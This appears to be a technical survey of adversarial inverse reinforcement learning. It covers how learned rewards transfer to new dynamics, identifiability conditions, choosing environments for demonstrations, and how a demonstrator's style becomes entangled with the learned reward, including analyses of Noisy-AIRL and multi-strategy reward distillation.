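AIRL's remedy requires the true reward to depend only on the state, and many rewards do not. The usual reward for the simulated hopper, for example, includes a penalty on effort, which depends on the action. The true reward in the left-right case likewise depends on the action, so the remedy would fail there. A state-only reward can explain the demonstrator's preference for right only by valuing y above x. After the swap, an agent trained on that reward would go left to reach y, although the demonstrator would still go right. Choosing a state-only form therefore means assuming that the demonstrator cares about where they end up and not about how they move.

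The argument is also weaker in stochastic environments. The proof of exact recovery covers only deterministic dynamics. When the dynamics are stochastic, Fu and colleagues treat f as an estimate of the advantage from a single sampled next state. Their proof of the first theorem also infers equal values from equal averages without enough justification. If an action leads to A or B at random, the proof constrains only the average of k over the two states, so k(A) and k(B) can differ even though the states are linked.

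The leftover constant doesn't affect which policy is best when all episodes have the same length, but it can when episodes can end early, as with the always-positive rewards in the previous section. A state-only reward also doesn't remove a demonstrator's style, since a preference for a leaning pole is a preference about states.

### The transfer tests of 2017

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small problems with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. The agent earned a reward of 1 for any action in one state and nothing elsewhere. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant, while AIRL with a state-action reward recovered a shaped advantage. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained new policies on the recovered rewards. The policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while the one trained on the state-action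 reward did only slightly better than acting at random. The state-only result is encouraging because the proof of exact recovery does not cover random transitions.

The other two tests used continuous control. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal, and a wall forces it to go around on the left during training and on the right during testing. In the second, the ant learns to run and is then tested with two of its front legs shrunk and disabled. Fu and colleagues report average scores over five runs, and higher is better.

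| Method | Maze with moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy reused without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. The state-action reward encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked, and scored slightly worse than reusing GAIL's policy. On the ant, only the state-only version of AIRL produced any forward movement. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations.

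Fu and colleagues describe the behaviour in their transfer tests as optimal or near-optimal. This fits the maze, but the ant reached only 41% of the score that the true reward made possible. The table also shows that a state-only form does not help if the underlying method learns badly, since GAN-GCL failed with both forms. In the continuous tasks, AIRL's g was a linear function and only h was a neural network with hidden layers, so the small capacity of g may partly explain the results.

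### Soft actor-critic and a disputed proof

Later researchers who used AIRL as a baseline often found that its rewards transferred poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm caused the poor transfer. They compared PPO with SAC, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward.

For imitation, SAC learned faster than PPO on four simulated movement tasks and came close to the expert's score. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm, though, because the SAC version also made several policy updates for each discriminator update, and the experts were SAC policies.

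Rewards learned with PPO transferred better than those learned with SAC, which is why the previous section advises learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC. Zhang and colleagues repeated the 2017 maze and ant tests and added two transfers to a more complicated maze and one to an ant with legs twice as long. They tried each algorithm at both stages, with five runs per combination. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. The recommended combination scored close to a policy trained on the true reward in all five tests, while using PPO for both stages did well only on the original maze. The ant's low score in 2017 may therefore reflect the difficulty of training a policy on the learned reward as well as errors in the reward itself.

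The successful combination did not depend on stopping training at one particular step. Zhang and colleagues saved the maze reward at six points between 4 and 5 million training steps and the ant reward at six points between 9 and 10 million, and all twelve saved rewards produced good policies.

It is less clear why rewards learned with SAC transfer badly. Zhang and colleagues blame the entropy bonus, and derive an extra term in the learned reward:

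γα E[log π\*(a′|s′)]

Here α is the weight on the bonus and π\* is the demonstrator's policy, which depends on the training environment. But the derivation assumes that the demonstrator maximises return alone. AIRL assumes a demonstrator who also values entropy, and if SAC uses the same weight on entropy as the demonstrator, the term cancels. Even under Zhang and colleagues' assumption, a demonstrator who always takes the single best action does so with probability 1, so log π\* is zero for that action.

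*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, written later that year by two of the same researchers, instead attributes the failure to the variance that comes from reweighting old experience to match the current policy. Standard SAC does not use such weights, so this explanation is doubtful as well. The failure may also come from counting entropy twice, because AIRL's reward for the policy, f − log π, already contains an entropy bonus and SAC adds another. Testing an algorithm that reuses old experience without an entropy bonus could help separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues tried one, TD3, but its scores varied too widely between runs to help.

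Zhang and colleagues also proposed replacing decomposability with a condition on a single matrix. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the demonstrator's policy, and let I be the identity matrix. They require P − I to have rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states and the rank is the number of independent rows. *On Reward Transferability* calls this condition necessary and sufficient, and shows that large random matrices meet it with high probability. It concludes that AIRL's form of reward is not what limits transfer.

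But the condition is not sufficient. In the three-state example, P − I has the required rank of 2, yet AIRL can learn the faulty reward of 3, −2 and −4. The proof averages over the demonstrator's actions, so it drops the requirement that the equation for r′ hold for each action separately. The random matrices are also unlike most physical tasks, because nearly all of them let the agent jump from any state to any other in one step. The analysis allows for some obstacles, but in a real maze almost every jump is impossible.

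Zhang and colleagues have a valid objection to decomposability. They describe an environment in which one state, S, leads to all three states with equal probability, and the other two, A and B, lead only to themselves. All three states are linked, but the demonstrations don't reveal the reward if the moves happen by chance whatever the agent does. A better test compares the actions directly. A state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if constants are the only functions of the state that have the same expected next value under every action. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) state this test as a rank condition in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and credit it to earlier work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch. The test correctly rejects the three-state example, because a function that is equal at A and B but different at S also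 has the same expected next value under every action.

### Demonstrations from more than one environment

A state-only form removes the ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. An engineer can instead gather more evidence by watching demonstrators with the same reward in environments with different dynamics. In the left-right case, a demonstrator who still goes right after the swap cares about moving right, and one who switches to left cares about reaching y.

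Rolland and colleagues worked out when two environments are enough. For a demonstrator with policy π in a known environment, every choice of value function v gives exactly one reward that explains the behaviour:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The weight λ sets how much the demonstrator values entropy. With one demonstrator, the reward r has as many free parameters as there are states. A second demonstrator in another environment gives a second expression for the same r. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each state-action pair. The 2|S| unknowns are the values of every state in both environments. Adding a constant to the reward never changes the behaviour, so one unknown always stays free. The reward is identifiable up to that constant exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

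This test allows the reward to depend on the action. The matrix contains only transition probabilities and discount factors, so someone who knows these can check a pair of environments before collecting any demonstrations. The check is fragile when the probabilities are estimated, because small errors can change the matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues derive a separate condition for that case. The test also assumes that both demonstrators pursue exactly the same reward, but people with different styles pursue different rewards.

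Some rewards cannot be recovered from demonstrations, however many environments the engineer uses. Rolland and colleagues prove this for tasks with an exogenous variable, which changes on its own whatever the agent does, such as the weather or the stock market. A driver may enjoy sunshine but cannot cause it, so the enjoyment never affects the driving. This ambiguity is harmless in any new environment where the driver still cannot control the weather. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which a reward that fits two experts will produce an optimal policy in a third environment, even if it is not the true reward.

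A rank test gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't show when two environments are nearly alike. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on a graded measure from *Towards the transferability of rewards recovered via regularized inverse reinforcement learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024). For each environment, there is a set of changes to the reward that cannot be detected from demonstrations. The measure is the angle between two such sets. If the angle is large, demonstrations in each environment can detect many of the changes that those in the other cannot. A small angle means that a second environment adds little, and the reward may fail in a third.

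### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Villin and colleagues studied how to choose environments when demonstrations are hard to collect. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests demonstrations in the environment that should reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and affect behaviour.

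They proved that, after the first phase, the worst loss of return across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on the number of environments. For an environment outside the set, a further error remains, which more demonstrations cannot remove, if its best policy depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

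One experiment used 100 demonstrations from sets of 10 randomly generated environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, and tested the results in 1,000 new environments. Every pair of environments differed strongly in the "uniform" sets, while some pairs were much more alike than others in the "mixed" sets. The scores are the worst loss of return, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs, so lower is better.

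| Method | Uniform sets | Mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling first, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learned reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Variety among the training environments mattered more than how they were chosen. In the uniform sets, cycling through the environments cut the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and active choice improved on that only slightly. Active choice helped much more in the mixed sets, where cycling wastes demonstrations on nearly identical environments.

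The last two rows go against the usual argument for learning rewards, because the reward learned from demonstrations in a single environment transferred worse than a copied policy. These rewards could depend freely on the state and action, so nothing prevented them from becoming entangled with the dynamics. Villin and colleagues did not test AIRL or its state-only form.

In a second experiment, the algorithm chose among 100 random mazes. Active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. The algorithm often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable places are equally good.

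The version without the cycling phase did best in these tests, although the guarantee requires that phase. The theory also assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the demonstrator's degree of randomness is known. All the experiments used small problems that can be solved exactly, so it is unknown whether the method would work with neural-network rewards like AIRL's.

### Learning the reward and the new policy together

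The methods described so far finish learning the reward before they train a policy in the new environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that with this order, any error in fitting the reward to the equations of the training environment carries over directly to the new one, where it causes a proportional error in the estimated values of actions.

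An alternative, coupled minimax estimation, solves the equations of both environments as one problem, so the estimate for the training environment can adjust while the algorithm fits the new one. Near the correct solution, the direct effects of the leftover error cancel, and only effects of the order of its square remain. Errors from misjudging the dynamics of either environment do not cancel. The method also needs recorded transitions from the new environment, so it cannot prepare a reward for conditions nobody has observed yet.

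Coupling does not resolve the ambiguity of the reward, so Hao and colleagues resolve it in advance by fixing the average reward of a chosen "anchor" policy in every state. Their experiment used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 combinations of treatments, and the anchor policy was to give no treatment. They changed how patients respond and compared the coupled method with the two-stage one, using 25,000 episodes from the new environment and as few as 2,500 from the training environment.

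With the least training data and the least random target policy, coupling reduced the mean squared error in state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the policy's regret, the return lost compared with the best policy, fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

Hao and colleagues also tested a variant that starts from the two-stage solution and learns a correction. It reached the same regret of 0.168, but the mean squared error of its reward was 18.6, compared with 4.8 for the fully coupled method and 5.6 for the two-stage one. Most of the excess came from errors in the value of giving no treatment, which affect every reward the method recovers. Two rewards can produce equally good policies in a new environment even when one has almost four times the error of the other.

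## How a demonstrator's style gets into the reward

A reward can transfer well to a new environment and still be unfair to some of the people it scores. Suppose AIRL learns from someone who balances a pole while leaning it left. A state-only reward may transfer perfectly to a heavier pole, but it will still favour leaning left. This is entanglement with strategy, in which the learned reward contains preferences of particular demonstrators that are not part of the task.

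Task reward and style get mixed for three reasons. If all the demonstrations follow one strategy, they contain no evidence about which part of the reward is for the task and which is for the demonstrator's style. If they follow several strategies, AIRL fits one reward to the blend, and that reward may not match the task reward or any demonstrator's own reward. And because the discriminator learns only from the demonstrations and the current policy's behaviour, its scores for other behaviour are unreliable.

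### Demonstrations of one strategy

At AIRL's optimum, f equals log π_E. In the proof by Fu and colleagues, π_E is the policy that produced the demonstrations, whatever mixture of task and style shaped it. If the left-leaner is the only demonstrator in the four-position example, AIRL therefore learns rewards of 1, 0, −1 and −4, up to a constant. These values are correct for the strategy-combined reward that the left-leaner pursues, but it is a mistake to use them as the task reward.

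The reward of 1 at Left could be a task reward of −1 plus a personal bonus of 2. It could also be a task reward of 1 with no bonus, if the task were to lean the pole left. The left-leaner would behave identically in both cases, so without outside knowledge about the task, neither more recordings of the same person nor a better algorithm can distinguish them. Recording the left-leaner in a second environment can reveal shaping but not style, because the left-leaner prefers the same lean in both environments.

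The error appears when someone uses the reward to judge other people. Under R0, the two leaners both average −0.77 per decision. Under the left-leaner's reward, the left-leaner averages 0.55 and the right-leaner −0.59. A demonstrator who cared only about the task would score higher than both under R0, averaging −0.46, but would average only −0.04 under the left-leaner's reward, well below the left-leaner.

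Sorting the demonstrations by strategy and running IRL on each group recreates the left-leaner's problem within every group. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, point out that each reward is then learned from only a portion of the demonstrations, which leaves it prone to ambiguity.

### Pooled demonstrations of several strategies

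The obvious alternative is to put everyone's demonstrations into one dataset and hope that the styles average out. Suppose demonstrator i contributes a share wᵢ of the recorded steps, and ρᵢ(s) is the fraction of that demonstrator's steps taken in state s. In the pooled data, the frequency of taking action a in state s is then

Σᵢ wᵢ ρᵢ(s) πᵢ(a|s)

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, use the same kind of weighted sum to describe data from demonstrators of unequal skill. Dividing it by the pooled frequency of the state gives the probability of each action in that state:

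π̄(a|s) = Σᵢ wᵢ ρᵢ(s) πᵢ(a|s) / Σᵢ wᵢ ρᵢ(s)

The pooled policy π̄ is a mixture of the demonstrators' policies, weighted at each state by how often each person's data visit it. In the long run, an agent following π̄ takes each step as often as it occurs in the pooled data. AIRL can therefore reach its usual optimum, where the discriminator D equals 1/2 everywhere and an unrestricted f equals log π̄.

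No problem shows up in the loss, because the policy imitates the pool perfectly. π̄ is even the optimal maximum-entropy policy for the reward log π̄. But log π̄ need not be the advantage for R0 or for the reward of any demonstrator in the pool.

The four-position example shows how far off it can be. The table gives each reward relative to Centre, since adding the same constant to every reward makes no difference here.

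| | Left | Centre | Right | Fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward, R0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Average of the two leaners' rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Equal pool, share of decisions | 0.376 | 0.244 | 0.376 | 0.004 |
| Equal pool, learned reward | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 | −4 |
| 80% left-leaner, share of decisions | 0.548 | 0.244 | 0.204 | 0.004 |
| 80% left-leaner, learned reward | 0.81 | 0 | −0.18 | −4 |

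With equal amounts of data from both leaners, the probability of Left is the average of 0.662 and 0.090, which is 0.376. The learned reward at Left is log(0.376/0.244), or 0.43. Both leans now have a higher reward than upright, although R0 ranks upright first. Under the learned reward, the two leaners average 0.31 and the demonstrator who cares only about the task averages 0.14, which reverses their true order. A policy that maximised the learned reward without an entropy bonus would lean every time and earn −1 under R0, less than either leaner earns.

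The styles do not average out because AIRL averages probabilities, not rewards. For a single decision, the learned reward is, up to a constant,

R0(a) + log Σᵢ (wᵢ / Zᵢ) exp(αᵢ Sᵢ(a))

where Zᵢ is the sum that makes demonstrator i's probabilities add up to one. It is the same for both leaners, so it drops out. At Left, one leaner has a bonus of 2 and the other has none. The average bonus is 1, which would exactly cancel the cost of leaning. The formula instead gives log((e² + 1)/2), or 1.43, because exponentials give extra weight to strong preferences. An option that one group likes very much can therefore end up with a high reward even if the others have no liking for it.

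When the left-leaner supplies 80% of the data, the learned reward overfits to the majority. Left now has the highest reward, and Right falls below upright. The left-leaner averages 0.50 under this reward and the right-leaner −0.06, although they do the task equally well. In a task with many states, the same imbalance can arise even if everyone contributes the same amount of data. If the left-leaner visits a state four times as often as the right-leaner, the weights in that state are 80 to 20. The reward can then favor one strategy in some states and another in others.

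A more varied pool can reduce the error. If a third demonstrator who cares only about the task provides one-third of the data, the learned reward at either lean is −0.09. Upright is best again, but by 0.09 instead of 1. The outcome depends on which styles are in the pool and how strong they are, which an engineer usually doesn't know.

Chen and colleagues attribute the correlation of only 0.51 between AIRL's reward and the true task reward on the pole task to this kind of overfitting. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately from the other causes. They made their test trajectories by adding noise to policies, so some of the error could come from scoring behaviour unlike anything in training.

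### Why a state-only reward keeps the style

Making the learned reward depend only on the state removes shaping, but it does not remove a demonstrator's preference for certain states, such as the left-leaner's. If the left-leaner's whole reward depends only on the state, the first theorem of Fu and colleagues applies, and AIRL recovers that reward up to a constant, including the bonus for leaning left. The bonus then carries over to every new environment.

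The simulated demonstrators of Chen and colleagues had styles of this kind. One way of creating them was to add the following bonus to the task reward:

log q(z|s) − log p(z)

Here z is the strategy's number, p(z) is its prior probability, and q(z|s) is a trained classifier's probability that the current state belongs to that strategy. A policy earns this bonus by reaching states that make its strategy easy to recognise, such as those where a pole is held at a distinctive angle. The other bonus rewards a policy for being in states where its action probabilities differ from those of the other strategies. Both bonuses depend only on the state, so a state-only reward can represent them.

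Pooled data creates a further difficulty for a state-only reward. The learned preference between two possible next states comes only from the shaping term h, so it must be the same in every state from which the agent can reach both. In the pooled data, that preference may differ between states because each demonstrator's share of the data differs between them. AIRL then cannot fit the data exactly, and there is no reason for the reward it learns to be R0.

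A state-only reward helps with some styles of movement. If two people push a cart differently but it ends up in the same state, both pushes get the same reward. But if the pushes lead to different states, the learned reward wrongly favors the states that the demonstrator's preferred push leads to, as in the left-right case.

### Scores for behaviour outside the training data

AIRL's loss directly constrains f only on steps that appear in the demonstrations or the policy's behaviour. For any other step, the value of f depends on how the network happens to generalise from those steps.

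In the four-position example, the most important difference in R0 is the 4-point gap between an upright pole and a fall. The left-leaner falls in fewer than one in 200 decisions, so there is a 64% chance that 100 recorded decisions contain no fall. If the policy doesn't fall either, AIRL has no evidence about falls. So when the demonstrators and the policy are both good, the learned reward is least reliable for bad performances, which an evaluator most needs to recognise.

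The scores also depend on when training stops, because f is too high in states that the policy still visits less often than the demonstrators do. Suppose a half-trained policy has learned to lean left but not right, and visits right-leaning states a tenth as often as the pooled demonstrators do. The best f in those states is then too high by log 10, or about 2.3. A reward saved then would favour right-leaners only because the policy had not yet learned their strategy. The excess disappears as the policy learns to lean right, but another may appear elsewhere.

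Researchers call a reward that changes in this way non-stationary. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, explain that an adversarial discriminator learns only to separate demonstrations from the policy's current behaviour. After an update, the policy may behave in ways the discriminator wasn't trained on, and the resulting scores can push the next update in the wrong direction.

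They tested this on Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a related method for teaching simulated humanoids to move. It has a discriminator but no separate term for the policy's action probabilities. In one test, they trained a walking policy on 2, 5 or 10 million samples, froze it and kept training the discriminator. The rewards for the unchanged policy still varied widely, though less so after longer training. In another test, they scored motions at increasing distances from the demonstrations. The average score fell with distance, as it should, but individual scores were noisy.

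A changing reward may still be good enough for imitation. Diwan and colleagues compared AMP with their own method, which learns a fixed reward before training the policy. AMP matched the expert's poses more closely on four of six tasks and tied on one. As long as the discriminator keeps correcting the policy's latest mistakes, the policy can improve. An evaluator who uses one saved version of the reward to score other people's performances doesn't get these corrections.

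All twelve AIRL rewards that Zhang and colleagues saved late in training produced good policies. The stronger view reported in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022), that a converged discriminator cannot serve as a reward for training a new policy from scratch, is therefore too pessimistic for AIRL. But those tests used one type of expert at a time, and a reward can train a good policy without scoring other strategies fairly. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues say their own method inherits non-stationary rewards from AIRL, and they list this as a limitation.

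### Adding noise to the policy

One remedy is to show the discriminator a wider range of behaviour. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) did this with Noisy-AIRL in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*. They wanted to learn from mediocre demonstrations, which requires a reward that can also score behaviour much better or worse than the demonstrator's.

Their full procedure has four steps:

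1. Run AIRL on the demonstrations to get a first reward and a policy.
2. Replace a fraction η of the policy's actions with random ones, for many values of η between 0 and 1, and score the resulting trajectories with the first reward.
3. Fit a smooth S-shaped curve to the scores, showing how performance falls as noise increases.
4. Train a new reward network so that its total for each trajectory matches the curve at that trajectory's noise level.

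In the second step, AIRL's reward has to score behaviour unlike its training data. Noisy-AIRL therefore adds noise to the policy while the discriminator is still learning. It also multiplies each of the policy's terms in the loss by π(a|s)/π_η(a|s), where π_η is the noisy policy. This corrects for the random actions, but not for the unusual states they lead to. So even when π matches the demonstrator, the best f is the advantage plus an extra term, the log of the ratio between how often the demonstrator visits a state and how often the noisy policy does. This term lowers the reward in states that mostly result from noise.

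Chen, Paleja and Gombolay tested the procedure on three simulated robots and compared it with D-REX, an earlier method that also uses noisy trajectories but learns only from the ranking of their noise levels. They measured reward correlation, which is the Pearson correlation between the learned and true rewards of a set of trajectories (1 is a perfect match). The figures are averages over five trials.

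| Task | New reward, AIRL data | New reward, Noisy-AIRL data | D-REX, AIRL data | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0.917 | 0.941 | 0.895 | 0.860 |
| Hopper | 0.813 | 0.940 | 0.797 | 0.880 |
| Ant | 0.615 | 0.970 | 0.335 | 0.199 |

Noisy-AIRL raised the final reward's correlation from 0.615 to 0.970 on Ant and from 0.813 to 0.940 on Hopper. This final reward is the new one from the fourth step. The correlation of AIRL's own reward could be quite different, because the fitted curve smooths out errors in AIRL's scores before the new network learns from them.

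The D-REX columns suggest that the gain came more from better scores than from better trajectories. D-REX uses the noisy trajectories but not AIRL's scores, and with Noisy-AIRL's data it improved only on Hopper, while the new reward improved on all three tasks. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scores, because D-REX also effectively assumes that performance falls by equal amounts from one noise level to the next, and it may have failed on Ant for that reason.

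Policies trained on the new rewards far outperformed the demonstrations. On Ant, for example, the policy scored 3,944, compared with an average of 1,157 for the demonstrations and 2,185 for a policy trained with D-REX. For both methods, however, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay trained five rewards and used the one that correlated best with the true reward, which an engineer would not normally have. They also taught a robot arm a topspin table tennis stroke from five mediocre human examples. The arm succeeded in 75% of its strokes, compared with 20% when trained with ordinary AIRL.

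None of this tests whether noise helps with differences in style. Random pushes can make a left-leaning policy drop the pole, but they will rarely make it balance the pole skilfully on the right. They may even make the bias worse. If the policy reaches right-leaning states mainly by accident, the discriminator will associate those states with noise, and Noisy-AIRL will give a skilled right-leaning policy less reward for visiting them.

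### A limit of the data or a fault of AIRL

If all the demonstrations use one strategy, AIRL cannot be faulted for failing to separate task reward from style. It returns the demonstrator's whole reward, and the demonstrations do not contain the information any algorithm would need to divide it.

For pooled demonstrations, the reply is right only if the pool contains only isolated, unlabelled decisions. Two leaners with equal shares then produce exactly the same data as a group of people who all have a reward of 0.43 for leaning to either side. But most recordings contain many decisions by the same person. Suppose everyone makes two independent decisions. If the pool comes from the two leaners, people who lean both times do so to the same side almost four times as often as to opposite sides. If nobody has a preferred side, the two patterns are equally common. AIRL discards this evidence because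 it classifies each step separately, without regard to who took it.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, show how much it can matter to track which demonstrator did what. Their demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. Each knew about one portal and ignored the others, so only one demonstrator knew the best action at any given portal. Kim and colleagues compared a maximum-entropy method, which fitted one reward to all the data, with a method that treats each demonstrator as a separate constraint. The second method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's return is within a stated distance of the best possible return.

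Kim and colleagues measured each method's error as how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the maximum-entropy method's error barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, while the error of the method with separate constraints fell from 0.389 to 0.043. They explain that maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to frequent behaviour, even when it is not the best.

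A similar gap appeared with a language model that learned from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The model trained with separate constraints ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average. The maximum-entropy version did so only 32% of the time, worse than guessing.

The comparison is only indirect evidence about AIRL, because the baseline was not adversarial and the demonstrators differed in knowledge rather than style. The better method also requires an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best return, which an engineer may not know. Still, the comparison shows that fitting one reward to everyone's data can fail to use evidence that another method can use.

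A method can identify who took each step and still treat differences in style as differences in skill. Pan and colleagues train a classifier to predict which demonstrator took each step, and use it to estimate how skilled each person is. They assume that everyone mixes the same optimal behaviour with the same suboptimal behaviour, in different proportions. With the two leaners, their model could fit the data perfectly by treating left-leaning as optimal and right-leaning as suboptimal, or the other way round. Methods that model each strategy separately avoid this mistake, but they need some assumption about how to divide the reward between task and style.

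The defence is weakest for behaviour outside the training data. The reward changes during training while the demonstrations stay the same, so the changes come from AIRL's method. Noisy-AIRL also got a better final reward from the same demonstrations, just by giving the discriminator more varied behaviour to compare them with. Still, demonstrations of good performance contain little evidence about bad performance, and even Noisy-AIRL's full procedure assumes that the first reward's scores fall in roughly the right way as noise increases.

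## Splitting the reward into a shared part and a part for each strategy

Chen and colleagues proposed multi-strategy reward distillation (MSRD) as a remedy in 2020. MSRD learns a shared reward, R0, from everyone's demonstrations and a separate reward, S_i, for each strategy from the demonstrations that use it. An evaluator can then score performances with R0 alone, and an engineer who wants a robot to play in one style can combine R0 with that style's S_i.

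### How MSRD works

MSRD needs a label on every demonstration that identifies its strategy. In the table tennis task of Chen and colleagues, the labels were push, slice and topspin, and the method trained four small reward networks, one for the task and one for each stroke. Each strategy also has its own policy, π_i, and its own discriminator:

D_i(s, a) = exp(R0(s, a) + α_i S_i(s, a)) / (exp(R0(s, a) + α_i S_i(s, a)) + π_i(a|s))

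This is AIRL's single-step formula with the strategy-combined reward in place of f. All the discriminators share the R0 network, so every demonstration helps train it.

The method's name comes from network distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. Chen and colleagues first considered giving every combined reward R_i its own independent network and adding a penalty for its distance from R0:

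E_π_i[ |R_i(s, a) − R0(s, a)| ]

They write this distance as an L2 norm, which for a single number is its absolute value. The penalty expresses their assumption that experts put the task first, so that no expert's reward is far from R0. But R0 would learn only by copying the other networks, and until it had learned something useful, the penalty would hold them back. They therefore had each strategy network learn only the difference from R0, which lets R0 learn directly from the discriminators. The full loss is

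L = Σ_i ( −E_demo,i[ log D_i ] − E_π_i[ log(1 − D_i) ] + α_i E_π_i[ |S_i| ] )

The first two terms are AIRL's classification loss for strategy i, and the third is the penalty rewritten in terms of S_i. Training repeats the following steps for each strategy in turn:

1. Run π_i and record its trajectories.
2. Draw the same number of demonstrations labelled with strategy i.
3. Update R0 and S_i to reduce the loss.
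4. Score the recorded steps with R_i and improve π_i on those scores, using TRPO with an entropy bonus.

*Robot Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (Chen, 2020), a master's thesis, restates the method and adds that updating R0 only after a full round of strategies can make R0's training more stable.

Sharing R0 helps most with rare events. In the four-position example, 100 decisions by one leaner probably include no fall. With 20 strategies, 100 decisions each and the same rate of falling, the shared network would train on 2,000 decisions, which would almost certainly include a fall.

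### A weight that cancels out

Chen and colleagues describe α_i as the influence of the strategy on the combined reward. In their reading, a larger α_i also brings a stronger penalty, which stops the strategy from overwhelming the task. The printed loss does not work that way. Since R_i − R0 = α_i S_i, the penalty for any positive α_i is

α_i E_π_i[ |S_i| ] = E_π_i[ |R_i − R0| ]

The discriminator also depends on α_i and S_i only through their product. Doubling α_i and halving the strategy network's output leaves the combined reward, the classification loss and the penalty unchanged. Because α_i only rescales the network, it can affect how fast the network learns, but not which split of the reward has the lowest loss.

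The printed penalty has no other weight, so its strength relative to the classification loss is fixed at one, which is high. Suppose both strategy networks in the four-position example output zero. Both policies then imitate the pooled data and choose Left with probability 0.376, and each discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. The left-leaner chooses Left with probability 0.662, so raising that strategy's reward at Left would improve the classification loss by (0.662 − 0.376)/2, or 0.143, per unit of reward, but it would raise the penalty by 0.376 per unit. Lowering the reward at Right would change the loss and the penalty by the same amounts. Training can therefore settle with both strategy networks at zero and R0 equal to the reward that ordinary AIRL learns from the pool, which is higher for both leans than for upright.

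In this example, the strategies appear only if the penalty has a separate weight below about 0.38. Implementations seem to use a small weight. When Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues ran MSRD as a baseline in 2022, they listed a regularisation weight of 0.01 on the strategy rewards. With a penalty this weak, the classification loss largely determines each combined reward, and the penalty mainly affects how it is divided between the shared and strategy rewards.

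### What the split can identify

The demonstrations of each strategy determine at most its combined reward R_i, and only up to the usual ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning. As the first section showed, any function can be moved between R0 and the strategy-only rewards without changing the combined rewards. Adding strategies doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because each one adds one combined reward to fit and one more strategy-only reward to learn. The discriminators classify equally well under every such split, so only the penalty determines which split is learned.

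If each R_i is fitted exactly and R0 can take any value at each position, the best R0 depends on how the penalty measures the gaps between R0 and the combined rewards. If the penalty squares the gaps and weights every position equally, the best R0 is the plain average of the combined rewards. MSRD's penalty instead averages over each policy's own behaviour, so a gap counts for more at positions that the policy often chooses. With squared gaps, the best R0 is then an average weighted by how often each policy chooses the position. With absolute gaps, as printed in the paper, it is a weighted median, which for two demonstrators is the combined reward of whoever chooses that position more often.

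| | Left | Centre | Right | Fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True task reward | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Two leaners, plain average | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Two leaners, squared gaps weighted by visits | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 | −4 |
| Two leaners, absolute gaps weighted by visits | 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Third demonstrator added, plain average | −0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −4 |

The plain average of the two leaners' rewards no longer favors an upright pole, because the average bonus of 1 on either side cancels the penalty for leaning. Weighting by visits makes the error worse, because each leaner spends most of the time on the side with their own bonus. The left-leaner's reward of 1 at Left has a weight of 0.662, while the right-leaner's −1 has a weight of only 0.090. Both weighted versions give the leans a higher reward than the 0.43 that AIRL gives them on the pooled data.

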